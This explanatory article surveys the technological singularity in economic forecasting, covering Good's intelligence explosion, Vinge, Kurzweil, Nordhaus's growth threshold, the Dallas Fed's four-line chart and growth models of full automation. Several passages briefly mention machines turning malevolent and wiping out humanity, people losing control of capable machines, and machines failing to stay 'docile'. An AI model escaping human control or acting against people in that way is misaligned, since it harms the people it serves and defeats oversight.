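# The technological singularity in economic forecasting: machine intelligence, unlimited production and scarcity

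## What "technological singularity" means in futurism and in economics

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence (AI) surpasses human intelligence and technical change becomes too fast to predict. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century. Economists took it up later and mostly use the term more narrowly, to mean output growth that rises without bound, because they can measure and model output. Some economic forecasts now include singularity scenarios. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas has sketched a benign one, in which machines end scarcity, and another in which humanity dies out.

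For the benign version of the singularity to happen, machines would have to replace human labour and take over research, no scarce input could hold back the rest of production, the resulting abundance would have to satisfy what people want, and people would have to survive and receive a share of it. Economists disagree about each of these conditions, partly because different writers use the word "singularity" for different events.

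### From a mathematical term to a forecast

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity stops behaving normally, often by growing without limit. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, gives the example of y = 1/x, where y is 10 when x is 0.1, 1,000 when x is 0.001, and undefined when x is 0. Astrophysicists borrowed the word for the centre of a black hole, where theory gives infinite density. A black hole also has an event horizon, and light from inside it never reaches an outside observer. Writers on technology have drawn on both ideas, growth without limit and a horizon that hides what lies beyond it, and they do not always separate the two.

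The earliest known use of "singularity" for human history is in Ulam's (1958) obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. It recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not go on as before. The sentence comes just after a remark on von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose interest in abstract science, and it mentions neither computers nor machine intelligence. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, which is much more erratic than the behavior of 1/x near zero. Ulam does not say whether von Neumann intended the double meaning.

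The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and for a little more money a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected this to lead to an explosive development in science, far faster than any before, and guessed that it would all happen in 1978. He also expected efficient robots to cause unemployment, and said the machines would need to make useful economic suggestions "to compensate for the problems created by their own existence".

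Three years later, Good (1965) stated the argument briefly in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought someone would probably build one within the twentieth century. Kurzweil quotes the passage, as does Nordhaus (2017) in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, but both leave out the docility condition that follows, which distinguishes the benign version of the argument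 from the one that ends in extinction.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave the event its lasting name. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, presented the essay at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive by one of four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, interfaces that join people closely to computers, or biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected a rupture by analogy with the difference between animals and humans. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people can try out actions in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that run such simulations much faster again would put humans in the position animals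 are in now. At that point, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

Vinge insisted that superhuman intelligence was essential to a singularity, and that abundance alone would not count as one. Without such intelligence, he thought, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. In that case, he expected hardware performance to level off early in the twenty-first century because nobody could automate the design work needed for further progress, and people would remember the period as a golden age and an end of progress.

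Kurzweil, an American inventor, popularized the idea with charts. He argued that the rate of technical innovation doubles every decade and that the power of information technology doubles about every year. In a Q&A on *The Singularity Is Near*, he put the singularity at 2045, when the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he was writing. In a 2024 sequel, he keeps that date and expects AI to exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade. The choice of threshold looks arbitrary. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, points out in its critique *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* that the changes he expects in the early 2030s should already be profoundly disruptive, so it is hard to see why the singularity should require a billionfold margin.

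### Ability, unpredictability and growth

These writers describe different events under one name. Good's intelligence explosion is a change in ability, in which machines become better than people at intellectual work, including designing machines. Ulam's sentence and Vinge's phrase about discarded models describe a break in history that nobody can see past. Kurzweil's singularity is mainly a matter of speed, a phase in which technology "appears to be expanding at infinite speed" to an unaided human observer. Economists who ask about runaway growth mean growth in the amount of goods and services that people and machines produce in a year.

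Any one of these can happen without the others. AI might surpass humans at every intellectual task while output grows at an ordinary pace, because production also needs physical work. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones that much of the later literature builds on, argues that if physical tasks are essential, an explosion of intelligence may have only modest direct effects on the production of goods. It also models the opposite case, in which growth runs away even though machines have taken over only some of the tasks and no AI redesigns itself.

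Technology can advance rapidly without speeding up economic growth, as computing shows. Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, calculates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, but US economic growth did not accelerate. The Foundation for American Innovation calculates in *Kurzweilomics Revisited* that Kurzweil's reasoning implied US growth of at least 3.5 percent a year from about 2002. Up to 2024, growth exceeded that rate only in 2004 and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

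If models must be discarded at the singularity, a model of the singularity looks like a contradiction. Kurzweil replies that physicists draw conclusions about black holes without ever having been inside one. Economists assume, more narrowly, that a few relations will still hold whatever the machines invent, chiefly that output comes from inputs and that people or their machines choose how much to invest. This assumption deserves some suspicion, and Vinge's view gives no support for it, but it lets economists make claims that can be tested against data.

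People still use the term in looser senses. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, declared in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", while describing a continuous exponential curve without a decisive tipping point. In October, Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year. Economists can check such claims against the national accounts only if the word refers to a quantity.

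### Output, inputs and the 2 percent trend

The quantity is usually gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces for final use in a year. The value of a loaf of bread already includes the flour the baker bought, so the flour is not counted separately. Economists remove the effect of rising prices, so that growth means more or better goods rather than higher prices. GDP divided by the population is GDP per person, the common rough measure of living standards.

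US GDP per person has grown roughly 2 percent a year for well over a century, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. *Singularity or Stagnation?*, a commentary by the investment firm RHS Financial, describes economists and investors as used to constant growth of 2 percent "or so". At that rate, income doubles in 35 years, about once in a working life. In economics, a singularity means, at a minimum, a lasting break with this trend.

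To explain growth, economists write down a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. The most common one is named after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Y is output. K is capital, the equipment and buildings people have made to produce other things, and L is labour, the hours people work. In a bakery, the ovens and mixers are capital and the bakers' hours are labour. The number α (alpha), between zero and one, measures how much capital matters. If α is one-third, doubling the ovens while the same bakers work the same hours raises output by only 26 percent, because the bakers cannot keep all the ovens busy. Doubling the bakers alone raises output by 59 percent, and doubling both doubles it. The small gain from extra ovens is an example of diminishing returns, the main reason an economy cannot grow fast for long simply by adding machines.

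Income shares measure how income is divided between labour and capital. If the bakery earns 300 dollars after buying its flour and power and pays 200 of it in wages, the labour share is two-thirds. The other third is the capital share, which goes to the owners of the ovens. Under competition the capital share equals α in the formula, so economists can estimate α from national accounts. Nordhaus's broad measure of US capital income, which includes everything except pay, stayed between 30 and 42 percent of total income from 1948 to 2015. Economists call the combination of stable growth and a stable capital share the Kaldor facts, after Nicholas Kaldor, and most growth models aim to reproduce them.

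The letter A stands for total factor productivity, output per combined unit of labour and capital. The bakery raises it when a better dough schedule gets more bread out of the same ovens and hours. Economists can't observe A directly, so they compute its growth as the part of output growth that labour and capital don't explain. If capital grows by 3 percent in a year, hours do not change and α is one-third, the extra capital adds 1 percentage point to output growth. If output grew by 2 percent, the other percentage point is growth in total factor productivity. According to Nordhaus, total factor productivity in the United States rose by an average of 1.0 percent a year between 2000 and 2014.

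The elasticity of substitution, which is central to the debate over a singularity, measures how easily one input or good can replace another. Butter and margarine replace each other easily, but a left shoe cannot replace a right one. The elasticity is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Suppose machine time in the bakery becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to a baker's time. With an elasticity of 2, the owner uses about 20 percent more machine time per hour of work, and machines' share of the bakery's costs rises. With an elasticity of 0.5, machine time per hour of work rises by only about 5 percent, which does not make up for the lower price, so machines' share of costs falls. An elasticity of one, which the Cobb-Douglas function assumes, leaves the shares unchanged. Economists call inputs substitutes when the elasticity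 is above one and complements when it is below.

The elasticity of substitution between labour and machines has a large effect on output once machines become very plentiful. Suppose an economy makes one unit of output from one unit each of labour and machines, weighted equally, and machines then increase 10,000-fold while labour stays fixed. Output rises to about 2,550 if the elasticity is 2, and to 100 if it is 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, output stays below 2 no matter how many machines are added, because labour is what Aghion and colleagues call a weak link, an essential input that limits the total however well everything else goes.

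### A growth threshold and two kinds of explosion

Nordhaus uses this vocabulary to define the singularity. He treats information capital, such as computers and software, as one input and combines all other inputs with labour. If the two are substitutes, information capital accounts for a growing share of production. Since the economy produces information capital, more output leads to more of it, which raises output again, and the growth rate rises without limit. If they are complements, growth falls back to that of labour, however fast computers improve. To illustrate the timing, he simulates an economy with constant labour, an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 and technology that improves capital by 10 percent a year. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then becomes explosive after about 70 years.

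Nordhaus defines the singularity, by convention, as the time when economic growth crosses 20 percent a year. He needed a working threshold because a limit that lies in the future is hard to detect in present statistics. His tests on US data to about 2015 suggested that the singularity was not near. In his simulation, growth reaches 20 percent at about the moment when capital receives 80 percent of all income. At that rate output doubles in less than four years and would multiply about 350,000 times over a life of 70 years, compared with fourfold at 2 percent. Other economists use "explosive growth" for much the same range, in which output grows at ten times today's rate or more, roughly 20 to 30 percent a year.

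The threshold measures only how fast an economy grows, not whether its growth is accelerating. An economy that jumped to 25 percent growth and stayed there would qualify. If the growth rate instead rose slowly forever, the economy might take centuries to reach the threshold.

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two types of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, the model's output becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Both types are faster than exponential growth, which rich countries already have. In everyday speech "exponential" means very fast, but an economy that grows by a steady 2 percent a year is also growing exponentially.

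The table compares three invented economies. All start with an output of 1 and a growth rate of 2 percent, and growth compounds continuously. The growth rate stays constant in the first economy, doubles every 20 years in the second, and is proportional to output in the third, so it doubles when output doubles. Each cell shows output, with the growth rate in brackets.

| Year | Constant growth | Type I explosion | Type II explosion |
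|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |
| 25 | 1.6 (2%) | 2.2 (4.8%) | 2 (4%) |
| 40 | 2.2 (2%) | 5.6 (8%) | 5 (10%) |
| 45 | 2.5 (2%) | 8.7 (9.5%) | 10 (20%) |
| 49 | 2.7 (2%) | 13 (11%) | 50 (100%) |
| 50 | 2.7 (2%) | 15 (11%) | infinite |
| 100 | 7.4 (2%) | 59 million (64%) | no value |

The Type II column again follows the curve y = 1/x, where x is the fraction of the 50 years remaining. Output reaches 10 in year 45, when one tenth of the time remains, and 50 in year 49, when one fiftieth remains. The column shows little sign of this rapid growth in the first few decades. In year 25 the Type I economy is larger, and an observer with 25 years of good statistics could easily confuse the two. The Type II economy crosses Nordhaus's 20 percent growth threshold in year 45, but the Type I economy does not cross it until year 66.

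Infinite output is impossible, so no real economy could follow the last column to its end. A Type II result therefore implies that the model's assumptions must fail before the predicted date, because something the model leaves out will run short. That date may also be far off. Aghion and colleagues show that output becomes infinite at a finite date whenever the growth rate increases with any positive power of the level of technology, however small. Self-improving machines are one way to produce this feedback. If growth in the third economy rose only with the tenth root of output, output would take 500 years to become infinite.

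Feedback can also slow growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson describes two opposing effects on growth. A larger economy lets its members explore more innovations, which speeds growth up, but innovators use up the easy ideas first, which slows it down. World output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, so neither effect clearly dominated in that period.

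To Aghion and colleagues, Vinge appears to predict a Type II explosion and Kurzweil, with his date of 2045, a Type I. They add that such dates are ambiguous, since some writers mean the start of a new growth regime and others the moment of blow-up. Kurzweil clearly fits Type I, since he writes that growth rates "remain finite, although extraordinarily large" and claims that the exponential rate of improvement itself grows exponentially. Vinge is harder to classify. His essay has no equations and calls the event an "exponential runaway", which taken literally is not a singularity. But he also expects each generation of minds to create the next on a shorter time scale, which can be enough to produce one. If the first generation takes ten years, the next five, the one after that two and a half, and so on by halves, infinitely many generations fit into twenty years.

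## The benign version, the extinction version and the ordinary forecast

In June 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, a regional bank of the US central bank, published a short article whose main chart includes a singularity. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr of the bank's research department plot US GDP per person from 1870 to 2024 and extend it to 2050 along four paths. They note that the views are their own and not the bank's.

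### Four lines to 2050

Between 1870 and 2024, US GDP per person grew by about 1.9 percent a year, which multiplied it by about 18. This trend continued despite two world wars and the Great Depression. Wynne and Derr attribute the steady rise mainly to productivity growth.

Their orange line continues this trend. It represents a future in which AI is the latest in a series of technologies that keep living standards rising at the old rate, so growth might be slower without it. In a footnote to the speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) similarly says that as the effects of earlier inventions fade, the economy may need new ones just to stay near its trend. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* describes the line slightly differently, as growth with no effect from AI.

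The green line on the chart adds a modest boost from AI for ten years. Wynne and Derr consider a scenario of this kind more reasonable than the other two, which show a technological singularity. In the benign version, the red line, machines get smarter at a rapidly increasing rate until they can produce everything, which solves the problem of scarcity. In the extinction version, the purple line, machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence at some point in the near future, the machines turn malevolent and humanity dies out. The red and purple lines leave the trend soon after 2027, with the red line rising off the top of the chart and the purple line dropping to zero.

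Wynne and Derr call both extreme lines hypothetical and give no equation, growth rate or probability for them. The red line could therefore represent either a Type I or a Type II explosion, although its nearly vertical climb looks more like Type II.

The purple line ends at zero, but GDP per person is undefined once no people are left. It could even rise before then if machines kept producing while the population shrank. The line makes more sense as a picture of human extinction than as a forecast of output.

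Wynne and Derr see "little empirical evidence" that would lead them to put much weight on either extreme. The national accounts partly support them, since no earlier technology broke the trend for long. But a century and a half of steady growth is much weaker evidence about machine intelligence than about ordinary inventions, because no earlier technology surpassed human intelligence. Growth can also be modest well before a blow-up, and in the Type II example of the previous section it was still only 4 percent a year at the halfway point.

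### What the modest boost is worth

In the article's text, the boost on the green line is 0.3 percentage points a year for the next decade. An economy that grows by 2.2 percent a year instead of 1.9 ends the decade about 3 percent larger. Both economies then grow at 1.9 percent, so the gap stays at about 3 percent until 2050. If GDP per person starts at 90,000 dollars, roughly the present US level, it reaches about 144,000 dollars after 25 years of trend growth, before inflation. The boost adds about 4,300 dollars, which fits the article's "only a few thousand dollars".

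Press reports often give a different number. In *Who's right about AI*, a Financial Times column, Thornhill writes that AI would raise trend growth to 2.1 percent for ten years, a boost of only 0.2 points. Moneywise gives both 2.1 percent and 0.3 points, although a trend of 1.9 percent plus 0.3 points makes 2.2. A later revision of the original article does not explain the mismatch. It still gives 0.3, and its note of 10 November 2025 mentions only three added references. The press probably took 2.1 percent from a label on the chart, and rounding could account for it. A trend of 1.85 percent and a boost of 0.25 points add up to 2.1, but round to 1.9 and 0.3. The difference matters little by 2050. A boost of 0.2 points would leave income about 2 percent higher, or some 2,900 dollars in the example above, which matches Moneywise's figure.

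Along the green line, the level of income is permanently higher, but growth is faster only for a while. Wynne and Derr think AI could do more than this if it speeds up the discovery of new ideas. They mention Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, whose developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, but describe such cases only as intriguing evidence.

The number 0.3 comes from the investment bank Goldman Sachs, where Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues estimated in March 2023 how much generative AI might add to growth in US labour productivity, or output per hour of work. They used a database of the tasks in more than 900 occupations and judged that AI could take on 13 of its 39 kinds of work activity, up to the middle of a seven-point scale of difficulty. This exposed about a quarter of all work to automation. They then assumed that about 7 percent of workers would lose their jobs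 and mostly find slightly less productive ones, while many others would get more done. They estimated a boost of about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, similar to the gains that followed the electric motor and the personal computer.

The estimate ranged from 0.3 to about 3 points, depending on the assumptions. The lowest figure comes from a case where AI can only manage tasks such as skimming a short article for its main point. In the baseline it can work out the interest cost of financing a building, and in the highest case it can analyse the cost of medical care at all US hospitals. Wynne and Derr thus based their reasonable scenario on an AI much weaker than the systems that already existed in 2025. Barr reports that models now match or beat people on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions.

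A guess of 0.3 points may still be reasonable, because slow adoption has much the same effect on growth as weak AI. Hatzius and colleagues cut their estimate to about half if the gains take 20 years to arrive and to a third if they take 30. Later work at the same bank, Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, put the boost to US growth at only 0.4 points by 2034. The ten years in Hatzius and colleagues' estimate also begin only when about half of all businesses have adopted the technology, and according to Barr only 17 percent of US firms reported using AI in December 2025. This late start makes no difference to income in 2050 as long as the ten years end before then.

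Boosts in the upper part of the range would raise income much more. With the same 1.9 percent trend, a boost of 1.5 points for ten years leaves income about 16 percent higher than the trend alone would, and a boost of 3 points leaves it about a third higher. Neither is close to explosive growth, since growth of 20 percent a year would multiply income about sixfold over the same ten years.

Evidence since the article appeared is mixed. Moneywise reports that in March 2026 Goldman Sachs still found no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the economy. In July, Davis reported in *International comparisons show AI effect on productivity*, also from the Dallas Fed, that US labour productivity had grown by 2.4 percent a year since the start of 2024, up from 1.6 percent in the five years before the pandemic. Three sectors highly exposed to AI accounted for 16 percent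 of all hours worked but 40 percent of the gain since 2024. The extra 0.8 points is more than the green line needs, but Davis stresses that he has found a correlation, and other causes may explain part of the increase.

### Drawing the singularity without a model

The chart quickly became famous. Jack Clark of Anthropic shared it, and Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank built a note to clients around it. The Blockworks newsletter *AI could send interest rates higher* suggested that it "may be the greatest chart in the history of economics". Barr cited the article in his speech as an example of predictions that range from the utopian to the apocalyptic.

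*Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, by Sean Richey, a political scientist at Georgia State University, points out that no model, regression or even spreadsheet is behind the extreme lines, and calls them "stories with axes". Richey does not object to the orange and green lines. He objects that people trust the Federal Reserve to test enthusiasm against data, and that it lends its authority to a popular story by printing it next to 150 years of statistics.

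Journalists' descriptions of the chart give this objection some force. Thornhill joked that central banks rarely "model the economic impact of human extinction", and Blockworks also described the article as modelling. In the Fortune report *AI's productivity gains are years away*, Rogelberg (2026) called the chart's three outcomes for AI "data". Wynne and Derr had called both lines "hypothetical", but a reader who sees only the picture can easily miss that.

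There is still a good case for drawing the two extreme lines, because an unlikely outcome can matter more than a likely one if it is large enough. A 1 percent chance that AI makes income in 2050 ten times its trend level would raise average expected income by 9 percent, three times as much as the green line does. Extinction matters at low probabilities for a similar reason. A chart with only the orange and green lines would imply that only the two ordinary outcomes are worth considering, and no model supports that judgement either.

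Economic policy also has to start from some guess about the future. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) notes that policymakers cannot wait to see what happens. Barr uses scenarios for this reason, and thinks they help to ground discussion of the possible outcomes. The extremes predate the Dallas Fed's work. At Markus Academy (2023), a series of online talks from Princeton, the economist Charles Jones presented a model in which AI might bring infinite consumption in finite time or cause human extinction. The Australian economist and minister Andrew Leigh, in remarks published by the Australian Treasury (2026), has criticised economists for neglecting extinction risk.

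A drawn line doesn't show how much weight it deserves. In September 2026 Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the Anthropic Institute, instead computed three scenarios for the years to 2030. Their model starts from how much of today's cognitive work AI can do and derives GDP, wages and unemployment from it. In the modest scenario AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth, and in the extreme one growth reaches 15 percent a year. Readers who dislike a result can look for the assumption that causes it. But the model stops in 2030, and even its extreme scenario stays below Nordhaus's threshold of 20 percent.

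Reid notes that the chart also has no line for what he calls "a damp squib", in which the AI bubble bursts or slowly deflates and productivity barely rises. Barr describes a similar case, in which a shortage of training data, electricity or capital stalls progress and the main danger moves from the labour market to the financial system.

### Five versions of the future

The Dallas Fed chart measures only output per person. The benign singularity also involves what machines can do, whether people stay in control of them, and who owns them. Since these can vary separately, two singularity lines are too few. The table sets out five versions, and the two in the middle are missing from the chart.

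| Version | Machine ability | Output | Human control | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign abundance | Machines surpass people and can produce everything | Rises so far that scarcity ends | People keep control, or the machines remain harmless | Wide enough for everyone to benefit, through shares, taxes or public ownership |
| Extinction | Machines surpass people | May be high or low beforehand; worth nothing to people afterwards | Lost | No human owners remain |
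| Abundance owned by few | Machines can do nearly all work | Rises steeply | A small group controls the machines | A few owners receive most of the income |
| Superintelligence without an output explosion | Machines surpass people at intellectual work, but other essential tasks stay slow | Grows faster than now, but well short of 20 percent a year | Uncertain, because slow growth does not make the machines safe | Could be wide or narrow |
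| Slow acceleration | Machines help workers and replace some of them | Trend growth plus a few tenths of a point, perhaps one or two points | As with today's technology | Much as now, with some shift from wages to capital income |

Benign abundance and abundance owned by few could produce the same red line. If a hundred people have 90,000 dollars each and output rises tenfold, equal sharing gives each of them 900,000 dollars. If one of them owns the machines and takes the whole gain, that person receives an extra 81 million dollars and the other 99 still have 90,000 each. GDP per person is 900,000 dollars in both cases. Wynne and Derr do not discuss who owns the machines in their benign version. Barr does, in a scenario he calls a "jobless boom", where AI agents replace many professional and service workers and the gains may go to a small group of capital owners and "AI superstars". Fortune's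 *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) describes a similar split in the extreme scenario of Jones and colleagues, with a far richer society and unemployment well above that of an ordinary recession.

Several estimates assume AI close to superintelligence but do not predict an output explosion. RAND, a US research organisation, simulated a world in which autonomous AI can completely replace human workers and compared it with one in which AI remains a tool. The autonomous version grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, a large gain but far short of an explosion. The simulation assumes that the AI is safe and does what people want, which RAND describes as unproven. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a 2026 survey of economists, AI specialists, skilled forecasters and members of the public. Respondents were asked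 to suppose that AI advances rapidly by 2030, and only those from the AI industry expected growth above 4 percent a year.

*From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), a Korea Times column by an Oxford researcher, gives a simple reason. The sectors that AI could transform, such as manufacturing, law and banking, make up about 20 percent of the US and British economies, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by only 20 percent. The arithmetic is right if the rest of the economy does not change, but "only" understates the gain. Spread over ten years, a 20 percent gain adds about 1.8 points to annual growth, which is six times the boost on the Dallas Fed's green line and would nearly double the trend. That would be a historic boom in any setting other than this debate, where it counts as slow acceleration.

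The chart also ties extinction too closely to the singularity in output by starting the purple line where the red one starts. People could lose control of very capable machines while GDP was still growing by 2 or 3 percent a year. The danger depends on what the machines can do and how they behave, while output growth depends partly on factories and power plants, which take time to build. A machine could also fail Good's condition of docility without wishing anyone harm.

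## Machines that produce everything, including more machines

Factories and power plants take time to build, and today they also need workers, whose number grows slowly or not at all. This is the main reason output per person in rich countries grows by only about 2 percent a year. In the benign singularity, machines would do all the work of production, including making more machines. Economists have a simple model of what would follow.

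### Why more machines are not enough today

A country can add machines by investing part of what it produces, but it can't add workers that way. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models of advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek (2023) write output as a function of AK and BL, where K is the stock of machines, L is labour, and A and B are the productivity of each. Most estimates put the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour at one or less. When it is below one, a bakery with two bakers and unlimited ovens still bakes a limited amount of bread. As machines accumulate, output approaches BL, and output per person can then grow only as fast as B.

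Better machines do not remove this limit. An AI that only raised A would have the same effect as adding machines, so output would rise somewhat and then level off. The labour share would also climb towards 100 percent, because the scarce input earns the most, whereas in recent decades it has tended to fall. Trammell and Korinek (2020) apply the same reasoning to the past in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, the earlier and longer version of the review. If accumulating machines had driven growth, the capital share would have shrunk towards zero, but it has stayed at about a third.

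Two centuries of automation did not change this, because it was always partial. Aghion and colleagues divide production into many essential tasks and let machines take over some of them. When machines take over half of the remaining human tasks, the same workers can put twice as much effort into each task they still do, which has the same effect as a rise in B. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth settles at a constant rate, and some tasks are always left for people.

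### Output in proportion to machines

Now suppose that machines can do every task, so that a machine can stand in for a worker anywhere. Output becomes Y = AK + BL. The second term barely grows, while the first grows with every new machine, so before long nearly all output comes from machines and

Y = AK

Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. To find the growth rate, let s be the fraction of output that people save and invest, and δ (delta) the fraction of machines that wears out each year. The stock of machines then changes by sY − δK in a year, which equals sAK − δK. Dividing by K gives the growth rate of the machines, sA − δ. Since output is A times K, its growth rate is the growth rate of A plus that of K:

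g = g_A + sA − δ

Aghion and colleagues omit δ from this formula, although their equation for capital includes depreciation. K no longer appears on the right-hand side, so capital has no diminishing returns. The millionth machine adds as much to output as the first because it no longer needs a worker.

Suppose the saving rate is 0.2, depreciation is 0.05 and A is, for now, constant. If A is 0.4, growth is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year. If A is 1, growth is 15 percent.

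| A | Time a machine needs to produce its own equivalent | Growth per year | Output doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 years | 0% | never |
| 0.4 | 2.5 years | 3% | 23 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 15% | 4.6 years |
| 1.25 | 0.8 years | 20% | 3.5 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 35% | 2 years |

Whether full automation leads to explosive growth therefore depends on how fast machines can copy themselves. The US capital stock is worth about three years of output, so each dollar of capital, combined with labor, now produces about 33 cents of output a year. If machines replaced every worker but produced no more than that per dollar, and never improved, output would grow by about 1.7 percent a year, below the past trend. Explosive growth at this saving rate would require machines that reproduce their own value in less than ten months.

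The saving rate may change too. With A at 1, raising s from 0.2 to 0.4 would lift growth from 15 to 35 percent. Trammell and Korinek find it hard to predict whether the saving rate would rise or fall. People who live on wages save less than people who live on capital, so a shift of income towards capital could raise saving. In other models, retirees own most of the capital and spend it, so the same shift could lower saving.

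Machines have also improved for a long time, and in the AK model steady improvement makes growth accelerate. If A starts at 0.4 and rises by 2 percent a year, the economy's growth rate starts at 5 percent. It reaches 13 percent after 35 years, when A has doubled, passes 20 percent after 53 years, and is 56 percent after a century. The growth rate has no ceiling because A has none, but both A and output are finite at every date, which makes this a Type I explosion. Output could become infinite at a finite date only if production sped up the improvement of A, as it might if machines also did the research.

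Trammell and Korinek show that saving cannot fall fast enough to stop this acceleration unless people become less and less willing to postpone consumption for a higher return as they get richer.

### Machines that only make machines

Rapid growth is possible even if machines replace workers only in making machines, while consumer goods still come from a Cobb-Douglas mix of machines and labour. The stock of machines then grows at sA − δ, and consumption grows at α times that rate. If the stock of machines grows by 15 percent a year and α is one-third, consumption grows by 5 percent a year, and the labour share in consumer goods stays constant. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it needs an elasticity of substitution between machines and labour of exactly one in consumer goods. With a lower elasticity, labour would again limit consumption.

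The reverse case, in which robots can do ordinary jobs but are poor at building robots, is less favourable to growth. The economists Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray modelled it in 2017, and the earlier version of the review by Trammell and Korinek gives a simplified account. One unit of robot work replaces one worker in ordinary production, but only a fraction D of a worker in making robots. Suppose a worker with plenty of equipment can produce three units of robot work. If D is 0.5, each unit of robot work produces 1.5 new units, and the robot workforce multiplies without human help. If D is 0.25, each unit produces only 0.75, so every round is smaller than the one before and people remain the scarce input. Such robots would raise the maximum level of output once, without changing the long-run growth rate.

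### Imperfect substitutes and Nordhaus's 70 years

Nordhaus derives a growth explosion without assuming that machines can do everything equally well. He finds that it matters how easily information, meaning computers, software and what they produce, can replace everything else, both in what people buy and in how firms produce.

On the consumption side, Nordhaus imagines an economy with two products, information and handicrafts, in which productivity rises by 10 percent a year in information and 1 percent in handicrafts, so information keeps getting cheaper. If people readily switch to the cheaper product, they spend more and more of their money on information, and growth in total consumption rises towards 10 percent. If they do not, handicrafts come to account for most spending and growth falls towards 1 percent. The first outcome would be a historic boom, but he does not count it as a singularity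 because growth could never exceed that of the faster sector.

Substitution in production has no such ceiling, because information capital is an input that the economy itself produces. In Nordhaus's model, where a is the capital share, h the yearly improvement in capital and n the growth of the labour force, output grows at

g = a(h + sY/K − δ) + (1 − a)n

If the elasticity of substitution is below one, a falls towards zero and growth falls to n. If it is exactly one, a stays constant and growth settles at n + h · a/(1 − a). With constant labour, a capital share of one-third and machines that improve by 10 percent a year, growth is 5 percent. If the elasticity is above one, a rises towards one and the economy becomes the AK economy with an improving A, so growth increases without limit. Similarly, the earlier version of the review by Trammell and Korinek explains that growth depends on whichever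 grows more slowly while machines and labour are complements, and on whichever grows faster once they are good substitutes.

This result surprised Nordhaus, so he ran a simulation to check whether it was a mistake or would matter only millennia from now. With an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 percent a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Wages also soar, because machines do not fully replace workers.

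A rough calculation shows why growth takes so long to accelerate. With an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of capital income to labour income rises only as the fifth root of effective capital per worker. Growth in the simulation crosses 20 percent a year when capital receives 80 percent of income. If capital starts with a third, the ratio must increase eightfold to reach that point, so effective capital per worker must increase by a factor of 8 to the fifth power, or about 33,000. This takes about 70 years if better machines contribute 10 percent a year and additional machines another 5. With an elasticity of 2, a 64-fold increase would be enough and would take about 28 years.

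The simulation assumes an elasticity of 1.25, and a value of 0.8 would produce stagnation instead of explosive growth. It also requires capital to keep improving by 10 percent a year for seven decades. Computers have improved faster than that, but buildings and trucks have not.

### Rising wages as a cause of full automation

In these models, technology has to change before workers become dispensable. Trammell and Korinek also describe a case in which ordinary growth is enough, building on an old observation that expensive labour encourages firms to mechanise. Suppose engineers know how to build a robot that can do any job, but it costs ten million dollars. Nobody buys one, because workers are far cheaper. But wages rise as the economy grows, and the robot's price does not have to, so the robot can eventually become cheaper than workers.

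In their model, firms can use capital either as equipment for workers or as robots that replace them. As long as all capital is equipment, the return on another piece of it stays constant while wages keep rising, so at some point a robot becomes the better investment. This happens when

K/L > (1/θ) · α/(1 − α)

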